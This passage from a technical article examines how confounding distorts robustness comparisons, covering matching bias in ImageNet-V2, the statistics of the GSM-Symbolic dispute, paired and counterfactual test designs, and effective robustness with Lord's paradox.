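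Suppose 7 of 10 workers select a photograph. By Bayes' rule, its expected true selection frequency is $(7+3)/(10+5) = 0.667$ if it came from the original set, but $(7+2)/(10+4) = 0.643$ if it came from the pool.

To build the matched set, the researcher accepts each pool photograph with a probability proportional to its density-ratio weight, original set over pool. If the true value $s$ were known, the weight would be $2s$. With only a reading of $k$ selections out of 10, it is $(k+2)/7$. A photograph with true value $s$ gets $10s$ selections on average, so its average weight is

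$$\frac{10s+2}{7} = \frac{10}{14}\cdot 2s + \frac{4}{14}\cdot 1.$$

The first term contains the correct weight, $2s$. The second gives every photograph in the pool the same weight, which amounts to no selection at all. The matched set is therefore 10/14 the intended distribution and 4/14 the unfiltered pool, and its mean is

$$\frac{10}{14}\times 0.6 + \frac{4}{14}\times 0.5 = 0.571,$$

instead of 0.600. With $n$ workers, the general result is

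$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

Using 40 workers raises the mean to 0.591, but no finite number of workers removes the bias completely. Adding more photographs does not reduce it. The readings used for matching still average exactly 0.600 in the matched set, so detecting the bias requires new readings.

Like any difference in mix, the shortfall can lower one model's accuracy more than another's. Suppose model A's accuracy rises by 0.2 points for each point of true selection frequency, and model B's by 0.8. The shortfall of 2.9 points in the mean then lowers A's accuracy by about 0.6 points and B's by about 2.3, so B looks less robust by 1.7 points even if both models respond to the new photographs in the same way. Matching on measured selection frequency has removed only part of the confounding. The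 same would happen with a difficulty score based on a few human solvers or a few model runs, if the shifted examples came from a harder pool.

### Tests on the original annotations

Engstrom and colleagues looked for signs of this bias in the annotations Recht's team had collected. If noise causes the problem, using fewer workers should make it worse. Without matching, accuracy was 20.8 points lower on the Flickr candidates than on the original set. Reweighting the candidates to match the original readings reduced the gap to 14.0 points with five workers per photograph and 12.2 with ten. The gap was still shrinking at ten workers, which suggests that more workers would have reduced it further.

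They also repeated the matching with five workers and kept the other workers' judgements for checking. The matched photographs had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 according to the five workers, the same as the original set, but 0.69 according to the others.

Another test used an easier pool, containing only the candidates that at least two of four held-out workers had selected, and matched it to the original set using five different workers. Perfect matching would have produced equally easy test sets from either pool. The two sets' mean readings agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy was about 3 points higher on the set from the easier pool.

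### Remeasuring with 40 workers

These tests show that the bias exists, but ten workers per photograph are too few to estimate its full effect. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgements from 40 workers per photograph, for all of ImageNet-V2 and part of the original set. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. This put ImageNet-V2 4.5 points behind, whereas it had been 2 points ahead in the earlier data.

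Both means were well above the earlier 71% and 73%. The new study paid workers more, admitted only those with a good record, and showed them grids with more ImageNet photographs. These changes make the means harder to compare across the two studies, but they are less likely to have created the gap between the two sets, because the workers didn't know which set a photograph came from.

The next step was to estimate how accurate models would be on ImageNet-V2 if it had the original set's distribution of true selection frequencies. Three successive methods reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to the following:

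| Method | Remaining gap, in points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise on the 40-worker readings | 5.7 | Readings equal true values |
| Extrapolate with the jackknife | 4.6 | Bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ |
| Model the true values | 3.6 ± 1.5 | The fitted curves and the noise model are right |

The first method is ordinary standardisation. The strata are the possible readings, from 0 to 40 selections, and the weights are the share of each reading in the original set. Readings from 40 workers are still noisy, so some of the matching bias remains and the 5.7-point figure is probably too high.

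The jackknife recalculates an estimate leaving out one worker at a time. The change from 39 workers to 40 indicates how much further the estimate would move with unlimited workers. In the toy model, the mean is 0.569 with nine workers and 0.571 with ten, and the jackknife extrapolates to 0.591. This is much closer to the intended 0.600 but still too low. Engstrom and colleagues think their own jackknife estimate also under-corrects, because the adjusted accuracy seemed to rise slightly faster than the $1/n$ rule predicts.

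The last method models the true selection frequencies in each set as a mixture of three beta distributions, treating each measured frequency as the result of 40 independent judgements with the same chance of selection. It then fits a smooth curve relating accuracy to true selection frequency, and averages that curve over the original set's distribution. This leaves about 30% of the original gap. The result could be wrong if the distributions or the curve have the wrong shape, although Engstrom and colleagues report that changing the number of parameters made little difference.

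The three methods rely on different assumptions, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the statistics are sound. It is weaker evidence that the annotations are sound, because all three methods use the same ones. None of the methods accounts for some workers selecting more photographs than others regardless of content. The original photographs may also have an advantage because they passed two rounds of screening, years apart, while the new ones passed only the second. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for these two effects would explain more of the gap. The rest could also include real distribution shift or adaptation to the old test set.

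Correcting for selection frequency makes sense here because Recht's team meant to hold it fixed. If the claim were about photographs whose labels people doubt, selection frequency would be part of the shift.

### What the correction changed about the models

The ranking of models by accuracy had barely changed. Among the models that Recht and colleagues highlight, the two largest changes in rank involved top models with nearly equal accuracy. The first-ranked model fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first, and both scored 72.2% on the new test set.

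Engstrom and colleagues summarise their correction with an average gap and a line fitted across models, but don't give a new ranking. The line shows that the correction shrank the average drop and also changed how the drop varied with accuracy. Before the correction, the slope was 1.13 ± 0.05, so a model 10 points more accurate than another on the original set had an expected raw drop 1.3 points smaller. More accurate models therefore seemed more robust. After the correction, the slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, and the same 10-point lead predicts a drop only 0.1 ± 0.9 points smaller. The corrected data no longer establish that more accurate models lose less, though they don't exclude it. They still show no clear sign of the diminishing returns that would suggest adaptation to the old test set.

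A simple model that Recht and colleagues offered as an illustration suggests why the slope might fall. Each photograph has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer follows a cumulative normal curve in skill minus difficulty. If a rise in difficulty lowers a strong classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 72.6%, the same rise lowers a weaker one's from 50% to 34.5%. The weaker classifier loses 4 more points, though only the difficulty of the photographs has changed. Correcting for the difference in difficulty would remove the stronger classifier's apparent advantage.

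### Humans and models on ImageNet-V2

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) also used these photographs to compare models with people. Five of the researchers trained themselves on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then labeled 2,000 photographs, half from the original set and half from ImageNet-V2. Many photographs show more than one object, so an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label. The five people's accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3% on the original photographs and barely changed on the new ones, while every model lost 5 to 8 points.

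The study also reported results for "fast" photographs, which took the labellers a median of 60 seconds or less. The drops, in percentage points, were:

| Participant | All photographs | Fast photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion extra images | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Five humans, range | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 1.0 |

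Shankar, Recht and colleagues concluded that robustness to small distribution shifts is a real problem for neural networks. They did not cite Engstrom's paper, which appeared at the same conference, so they did not consider how the matching bias affects this conclusion.

The bias can contribute to the difference between people and models if models' accuracy depends more on selection frequency than trained people's does. A photograph that confuses casual online workers may be easy for someone who has studied the classes for months and has a labelling guide. Trained people would then resemble model A in the earlier example, whose accuracy falls little on a harder mix, and part of their advantage would be a composition effect. Measuring that part would require both groups' accuracy at each level of selection frequency, which the study does not report.

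The fast photographs made up 77% of the original sample and 73% of the new one, a change that can account for at most about half a point of any of the three models' drops. The drops persist among the fast photographs, and the overall figures imply that they are larger among the slow ones. This is some evidence that difficulty for humans doesn't explain the gap between humans and models. But both groups are broad, and the time a trained labeller takes may have little to do with how often an untrained worker accepts a label.

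The human scores show that the new photographs are not too ambiguous to label correctly, and that a drop on this set is avoidable. But with 1,000 photographs from each set, the margin of error on one person's drop is about 2 points. Three of the five people had also helped annotate the photographs about a year earlier, although the other two did at least as well as most of those three. Models have since improved on the original set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best ones exceeded 97% when photographs could have several valid labels, close to the best human score from 2020. That figure does not cover ImageNet-V2, so it does not show whether the models' drop has narrowed.

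### Photographs with several valid labels

Standard scoring accepts only one label per photograph. If the new set has more photographs with several valid labels, models will lose more points on it for reasonable answers. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested this explanation on 315 models. Under standard scoring, accuracy dropped by about 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models dropped by less than 1 point. The change in scoring therefore helped some models much more than others and could alter a ranking by raw drop.

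However, the two sets' labels came from different annotation projects, which found more than one valid label on about 16% of the original photographs and 48% of the new ones. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), the source of the new set's labels, found two valid labels on 23.85% of photographs and more than two on 24.03%. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar and colleagues annotated both sets by the same procedure and, in a sample of 1,000 photographs from each, found much closer shares with more than one valid label, 30.0% for the original set and 34.4% for the new one.

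The samples and possibly the version of ImageNet-V2 differed, but much of the 32-point difference may reflect a more generous annotation procedure for the new set. If so, accepting any valid label would raise scores on the new set too much and make the gap look too small. This problem is less likely to affect the drops of 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues found. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that models do equally well or better on ImageNet-V2 on average, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 78 of the 315 models came within a point.

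Subtracting both corrections from the original drop would also be a mistake, because they may account for some of the same lost points. Workers may hesitate over a photograph because it shows several objects, which would give it both a low selection frequency and multiple labels.

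## Paired test sets and the GSM-Symbolic dispute

The trouble with ImageNet-V2 arose because researchers had to find new photographs comparable to the old ones. Researchers who can impose the shift directly can avoid this problem by editing an original example to make each shifted one, such as by blurring a photograph or changing the numbers in a word problem. Whatever the edit leaves alone then matches by construction, including properties that nobody has thought to measure.

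### What pairing fixes

Let $c_i$ be 1 if a model answers original example $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c'_i$ be the same for the edited version. With $N$ pairs,

$$\text{raw drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - c'_i).$$

This equals the difference between the two accuracies, so pairing doesn't change the size of the drop, but it narrows down the possible causes. If we group the pairs by a property that the edit preserves, such as topic, each topic makes up the same share of both test sets. The composition effect for topic is then zero, which rules out a Simpson reversal over topics.

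The guarantee doesn't extend to properties that the edit changes. If the new numbers in a word problem are also larger, the edited set contains harder arithmetic, and a model that is weak at arithmetic will lose more accuracy. A Simpson reversal is then possible again, with number size as the covariate.

### Clean and perturbed photographs

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers gain by keeping track of the pairs. A classifier can be right on both versions of a photograph, right only on the clean one, right only on the perturbed one, wrong with the same answer on both, or wrong with different answers. The raw drop in accuracy is the share of photographs it got right only when clean, minus the share it got right only when perturbed. A 5-point drop could therefore mean that 5% of answers changed from right to wrong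 and none from wrong to right, or that 20% changed from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right.

Some questions can't be answered without knowing which perturbed image came from which clean one. In one of their examples, a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on one clean image and 0.6 on another. On the perturbed versions, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% however the images are paired, but the pairing matters to a user who accepts only predictions with at least 80% confidence. If the 0.9 became 0.6, the user loses a confident right answer, though the prediction is still right. If it became 0.2, a confident right answer has become a confident wrong one.

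They also tested whether artificial corruptions can predict which images a classifier will get wrong when someone photographs them again from a screen or a print. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right class under corruption. The riskiest 20% contained, on average, 67% of the failures in mild screen tests and 45% in mild print tests, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked by confidence on the clean image. Swapping scores between images of the same class made the ranking worse, so the scores carried information about individual images that stratifying by class would miss.

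A digital corruption keeps the scene and its objects the same, but it may remove the evidence needed to recognise them. Heavy blur, for example, may leave too little detail for any model to recognise the object. Digital corruptions also cannot fully stand in for physical conditions, since more than half of the failures in the print tests lay outside the riskiest 20%.

### The GSM-Symbolic templates

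The best-known dispute over a paired design concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. It is so widely used that many language models may have seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates in which names and numbers could vary, subject to conditions such as divisibility. They generated 50 versions of each question, all with the same solution steps as the original, making 50 test sets of 100 questions.

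Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 22 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average across the sets of variants. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores fell further when the numbers changed than when only the names did. The researchers suggested that some models might have trained on the original questions. They concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile and probably closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to formal logic.

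Comparing the effect of changing names with the effect of changing numbers does not by itself show whether a model memorised the original answers. Memorisation would make a model do worse with new numbers, but so would a tendency to make more mistakes with larger numbers, if the new numbers were larger.

### Were the drops larger than chance?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) objected that each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. Using Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, it found a significant difference between original and variant scores for just 4 of the 25 models. Of these, Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the variants, and Llama-3-8B did better. Tests on two sets of seven less closely related models gave weak evidence of a general decline (one-sided p-values of 0.023 and 0.039).

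Two of those four results rest on doubtful scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although their original scores differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share a score, 74.6%. The repeated scores may be a copying error. A re-evaluation in 2026 measured 47.7% for Gemma-7b and 47.4% for Llama-3-8B. Gemma's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama's gain of 13.6 points became a drop of 7.6.

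Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the blog post in a revised version of their paper. They had used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact, and had found significant drops for the overwhelming majority of models. They acknowledged that the drops would not be significant under the blog post's assumptions, but did not think extensive statistical testing would add much to their main point.

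The two positions judge Phi-3.5-mini's drop very differently. The model scored 88.0% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points between the 50 sets. The t-test divides the 5.9-point drop by the standard error of the variants' average, $3.38/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.48$, so the drop is about 12 standard errors. But the original questions are only one set of 100. If the numbers in them were typical of those in the variants, the original score would be like a 51st draw. It lies only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the other 50, which is not very surprising for a single model.

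Fisher's test has the opposite weakness. It ignores the pairing, so it counts variation in difficulty between templates as noise, even though the originals and variants share templates. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the templates and a 45% chance on the others. The standard error of its score on 100 questions is 4.6 points if we ignore the templates, but 3.8 if we account for them. The test may therefore have missed some real drops.

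### Larger numbers in the variants

The other objection was that the variants might be harder than the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate their templates with a problem that has a total of 62 toys and an answer of 14. The template for that problem draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original.

To estimate the effect of such a change, the ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how two models' accuracy at plain addition fell as the numbers grew. It then calculated each model's chance of getting all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% with the template's numbers. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, it was 99.0% and 98.2%. The same change in numbers would therefore lower Phi's chance by 4.5 points and Llama's by 0.8. But this is one template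 out of 100, so the figures don't show how much of the overall drops came from arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing ranges close to the originals, because they wanted to test reasoning and not arithmetic. They counted slightly fewer final answers with one or two digits and more with three, but judged the change too small to matter for modern models.

Given that aim, it makes sense to adjust for number size, which isn't part of the shift. The shift does involve changing the numbers, but the new ones need not be larger.

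### The 2026 re-evaluation

The re-evaluation reran 20 of the open-weight models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. It fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to each model's answers, with a separate baseline for each question. This preserves the pairing by comparing each original question with its own 50 variants. The change in performance was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After correction for the 20 tests, only Phi-2's change remained significant.

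It also found larger integers in the texts of the variants than in those of the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. So for some value, the share of integers at or below it was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

The re-evaluation then added a measure of number size to the regressions for the eight models with significant changes. Each model had its own regression, so the slope for number size could differ between models, as a comparison between them requires. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of a correct answer on the variants. These ratios compare versions of the same question, so they are further from 1 than ratios calculated from the accuracies would be.

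| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
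| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight models still had a significant effect after the adjustment, though again only Phi-2's remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The order of the models on this scale also changed. Phi-3.5-mini went from the second-largest effect to the second-smallest, and Gemma-2-9b went from the fourth-largest to the second-largest.

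But this is weak evidence of a reversal. Before the adjustment, the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' odds ratios were 0.11 to 0.79 and 0.17 to 0.92, which overlap almost completely. In percentage points, Gemma-2-9b already had the slightly larger drop. The re-evaluation also didn't test whether the models differed from each other, and two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

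The change in the estimates is more informative than the change in significance. On the log scale, the adjustment shrank the effect by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It shrank the effect by only about a fifth for Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b-it and Phi-2. The two Gemma models lost significance because their evidence was already weak, while Phi-2's effect was large enough to remain significant. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B the effect grew slightly, so larger numbers don't explain any of their drops.

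### When Python does the arithmetic

In another experiment, the eight models had to write a short Python function for each question, so that the computer did the calculation. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Its earlier 20-point drop, which had remained after the statistical adjustment for number size, disappeared.

The most likely reason is that the adjustment was too crude. It used only the size of the integers in the question and ignored fractions, decimals and the difficulty of each operation. Phi-2 may have struggled with arithmetic that this measure doesn't capture. As with ImageNet-V2, controlling for a rough measurement left some of the confounding in place. But asking for code changes more than the arithmetic, so Phi-2 may also have handled these problems better in that format.

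Changing only the wording of the prompt could also remove a drop. Rewriting its worked examples in a simpler style left a significant effect for only two of the eight models, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b. Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 0.2, but only because its accuracy fell by 14 points on the originals and 7 on the variants, which is not an improvement in robustness.

### What remains of the original claim

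The re-evaluation undermines the claim that the drops are significant for most individual models, but 19 of the 20 models still scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easy versions of their templates, all the models would tend to score lower on the variants.

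With so few originals, a non-significant result is also weak evidence of robustness. For Gemma-2-27b-it, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is consistent with either a severe decline or an improvement. The drops measured for individual models are also unreliable. The differences between the drops in the two papers have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, which is larger than the average drop. Doubtful scores in the original table and changes in the published versions of the models may explain part of this variation.

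Another experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues is harder to dispute. They added a remark to each template that seems relevant but does not affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Accuracy fell from 80.7% on the ordinary variants to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the study. Larger numbers cannot easily explain these drops because both sets come from the same templates, and the correct solution needs no extra arithmetic. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals.

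These results cover models from 2024 or earlier. The re-evaluation left out GPT-4o and the o1 models, and its researchers caution that their findings may not apply to newer models.

### Variants of graded difficulty

If difficulty is likely to change, a researcher can also change it on purpose. Mirzadeh and colleagues made easier and harder versions of their templates by removing or adding clauses. One problem asks for the cost of a phone call whose price per minute falls after ten minutes. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

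| Model | One clause fewer | Ordinary variants | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

These scores estimate how steeply each model's accuracy falls with difficulty, and differences in that steepness make composition effects unequal. If a shifted test set happened to contain questions one clause longer, Phi-3.5-mini would lose about 17 points and GPT-4o about 1, even if the shift itself harmed neither.

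The design holds the story and most of the solution fixed, but it cannot guarantee that the steps in difficulty are equal. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one reasoning step. The design also doesn't separate reasoning from arithmetic, as the ICLR Blogposts analysis points out, because extra clauses usually bring extra calculations. A model that gets each calculation right 95% of the time will get three in a row right 86% of the time, but five in a row only 77%, even if its reasoning is always correct.

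### Generated counterfactual images

Some properties cannot be edited directly. A researcher who wants to know whether a chest X-ray classifier depends on the patient's sex cannot X-ray the same person as a man and as a woman, and comparing real men with real women brings in every other difference between them. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model instead. The model infers the features particular to a patient from a real X-ray, then generates images of how the X-ray would look if the patient were another age or the other sex, keeping race, lung size and disease fixed.

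They generated 16 images for each patient, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. They averaged the classifier's predictions over the 16 images, and separately averaged its loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes.

To test whether this reveals bias, they built classifiers with known biases. For one group, they took a normal classifier for fluid around the lungs and altered it in three steps to predict a higher risk for women. The ordinary loss on real images barely changed in the first two steps, going from 0.444 to 0.445 and 0.443, then rose to 0.502 in the third. The average loss on the generated images rose at every step, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. Across all nine such steps, which included biases learned in training, the loss on generated images rose in an average of 8.66 steps, compared with 6.33 for the ordinary loss.

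The unaltered classifier also did worse on the generated images, with a loss of 0.594 against 0.444 on the real ones. The classifier may depend on age and sex, or the generated images may contain flaws that make them harder to read, and these figures don't show which. If one classifier is more sensitive than another to such flaws, it will look less robust for a reason unrelated to patients. The method also requires a correct causal graph. If the generator wrongly changes signs of disease along with age, the label no longer fits the image. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend validating the generator and keeping conventional tests on outside data.

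## Differences between the models themselves

Matching and pairing can make two test sets comparable, but they do not correct for differences between the models. One model may be more accurate on unshifted data, or may have been trained on data that resemble the shifted test set, and either difference can distort the comparison.

### Points, proportions and odds

Suppose a shift lowers model C's accuracy from 90% to 80% and model D's from 60% to 52%. Which model is more robust depends on how we measure the loss:

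| Measure | C | D | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 8 | D |
| Share of accuracy kept | 88.9% | 86.7% | C |
| Growth in error rate | 100% | 20% | D |
| Share of odds kept | 44% | 72% | D |

C loses more points but keeps a larger share of its original accuracy. This reversal does not depend on a covariate and would occur even if the two test sets had the same mix.

Point drops and proportional drops rank two models differently when the model with the higher baseline accuracy loses more points, but the ratio of the losses is smaller than the ratio of the baseline accuracies. C's baseline accuracy is 1.5 times D's, so if D loses 8 points, the two rankings differ when C loses between 8 and 12. When two models have the same baseline accuracy, all four measures rank them alike because each gets worse as shifted accuracy falls. The choice of scale therefore affects the ranking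 only when baselines differ.

Raw drops in accuracy tend to make weak models look more robust than they are, because a classifier that guesses at random has no accuracy above chance to lose. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes falls from 80% to 68%, a drop of 12 points. If it guessed at random on half of the images, it would fall from about 40% to about 34%, a drop of only 6 points. The share of accuracy kept would be 85% in both cases, which is a reason to prefer proportions. But proportions also make C look better than D even though C's errors have doubled. Someone for whom every mistake matters would care more about C's 10 extra errors per 100 questions.

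### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a study of 204 image classifiers, proposes the usual correction for baseline accuracy, which is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same baseline accuracy. In its example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it lost far more accuracy, so ranking by shifted accuracy would confuse robustness with general ability.

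For a model $f$ with baseline accuracy $x_f$ and shifted accuracy $y_f$, effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = y_f - \beta(x_f),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that a reference group of models predicts for baseline accuracy $x$. To estimate it, a researcher has to:

1. Choose the reference group. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness.
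2. Score these models on both test sets and convert each accuracy to log odds, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$.
3. Fit a straight line, $\text{logit}(y) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$.
4. Use the line to predict the new model's shifted accuracy from its baseline accuracy, convert the prediction back from log odds, and subtract it from the actual shifted accuracy.

Using log odds keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%. The line fits some shifts very well, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. It fits others less well, such as a set of video frames, where $r^2$ is 0.83.

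The effect of the correction is easier to see with a straight line in accuracy itself, $\beta(x) = wx + c$. The difference in effective robustness between models 1 and 2 is then

$$\rho_1 - \rho_2 = (\text{drop}_2 - \text{drop}_1) + (1-w)(x_1 - x_2).$$

If the slope $w$ is 1, effective robustness gives the same ranking as the raw drop. With any other slope, the predicted drop depends on baseline accuracy, so the two rankings can differ. An illustrative line of 1.1 × baseline − 20, in per cent, predicts a drop of 14 points for a model that starts at 60% and 11 points for one that starts at 90%. If their actual drops are 13 and 12 points, the weaker model has an effective robustness of +1 and the stronger one −1, which reverses their ranking by raw drop.

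Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it didn't always help. Models trained on a billion Instagram images scored +1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On one test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. However, among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered shifted accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The models did better than expected for their baseline accuracy, but the training had lowered that baseline. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces.

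### A difference in mix survives the correction

Effective robustness does not fix the earlier worked example, in which B lost less accuracy than A on both easy and hard questions but had the larger raw drop. With the same illustrative line, the results are:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% | +4.0 |
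| B | 91.0% | 80.1% | 68.0% | −12.1 |

A's lead is 16.1 points, slightly more than the 15-point difference between the raw drops. The correction uses each model's overall baseline accuracy, which doesn't show how much worse the model does on hard questions than on easy ones. B is weak on hard questions, so it loses 20 points when their share rises, and the correction counts this loss as a lack of robustness.

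The line removes the composition effect typical of models at a given baseline accuracy, because the reference models also took the harder test. If reference models at 91% were 15 points worse on hard questions, the line would account for a composition effect of 7.5 points. But it would not account for the extra 12.5 points that B loses because B's gap between easy and hard questions is unusually wide.

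A researcher can correct for both differences by standardising the accuracies of all models, including the reference models, to one mix and fitting a new line. With the original mix, A drops 6 points and B drops 3, while their baseline accuracies stay the same. B then has the higher effective robustness if the new slope is below about 1.26. The old line would be wrong here because it describes reference models on a different mix.

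### Lord's paradox

In 1967 Frederic Lord described a similar disagreement between two methods of adjustment. In his example, a university wants to know how its dining-hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. It weighs the students in September and again in June. Individual students have gained or lost weight, but the distribution of weights for each sex is unchanged.

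One statistician compares average gains, finds that they are zero for both sexes, and concludes that the food does not affect men and women differently. Another compares men and women who had the same weight in September, and finds that the men weighed more than the women in June. Both calculations are correct. Suppose that men average 75 kg and women 60 kg in both months, and that within each sex, each extra kilogram in September predicts an extra 0.8 kg in June. Among people who weighed 70 kg in September, men would then average 71 kg in June and women 68 kg.

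Comparing raw drops is like comparing average weight gains, and comparing effective robustness is like comparing students with the same starting weight. If two families of models have average baseline accuracies of 80% and 60% and both lose 10 points on average, their raw drops are equal. By the formula above, however, the stronger family is 4 points ahead in effective robustness if the slope is 0.8, and 2 points behind if it is 1.1.

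Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued in 1983 that both of Lord's statisticians are right as long as they only describe the data. To draw a conclusion about the food's effect, each needs an assumption about what the students would have weighed without it, which the data cannot test. Pearl agreed in 2016 that the data alone cannot settle the matter, and used causal graphs to show what does. If heavier students tend to choose one of two dining halls, starting weight is a confounder, and an analyst comparing the halls should adjust for it. In Lord's own example, however, starting weight is a mediator, because sex affects it. Adjusting for it leaves only the part of the difference between the sexes that does not pass through starting weight.

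Taori and colleagues call baseline accuracy a confounder, but it can play either role. Suppose a laboratory tests a new training technique on a larger model than its rivals used. Model size then raises baseline accuracy for a reason unrelated to the technique, and adjusting for baseline accuracy removes much of that advantage. If the technique itself raises baseline accuracy, then baseline accuracy is a mediator:

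$$\text{technique} \rightarrow \text{baseline accuracy} \rightarrow \text{shifted accuracy}.$$

A developer deciding whether to use a technique needs to know its relative robustness, which includes the benefit that comes through baseline accuracy. Effective robustness leaves that benefit out, so it is generally the measure a researcher needs to find out whether the technique does more than raise accuracy.

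### When the choice of original test set reverses the verdict

Measuring effective robustness also requires an original test set, and the choice is not obvious when models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set.

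The CLIP models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, while the ImageNet models did when the original test set was drawn from YFCC. In both cases, the models that had not trained on data like the original test set looked better. Unfamiliar images lower a model's accuracy on the original test set, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted one, so its actual shifted accuracy looks high by comparison.

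Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both original test sets. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets, they predict its shifted accuracy as

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b.$$

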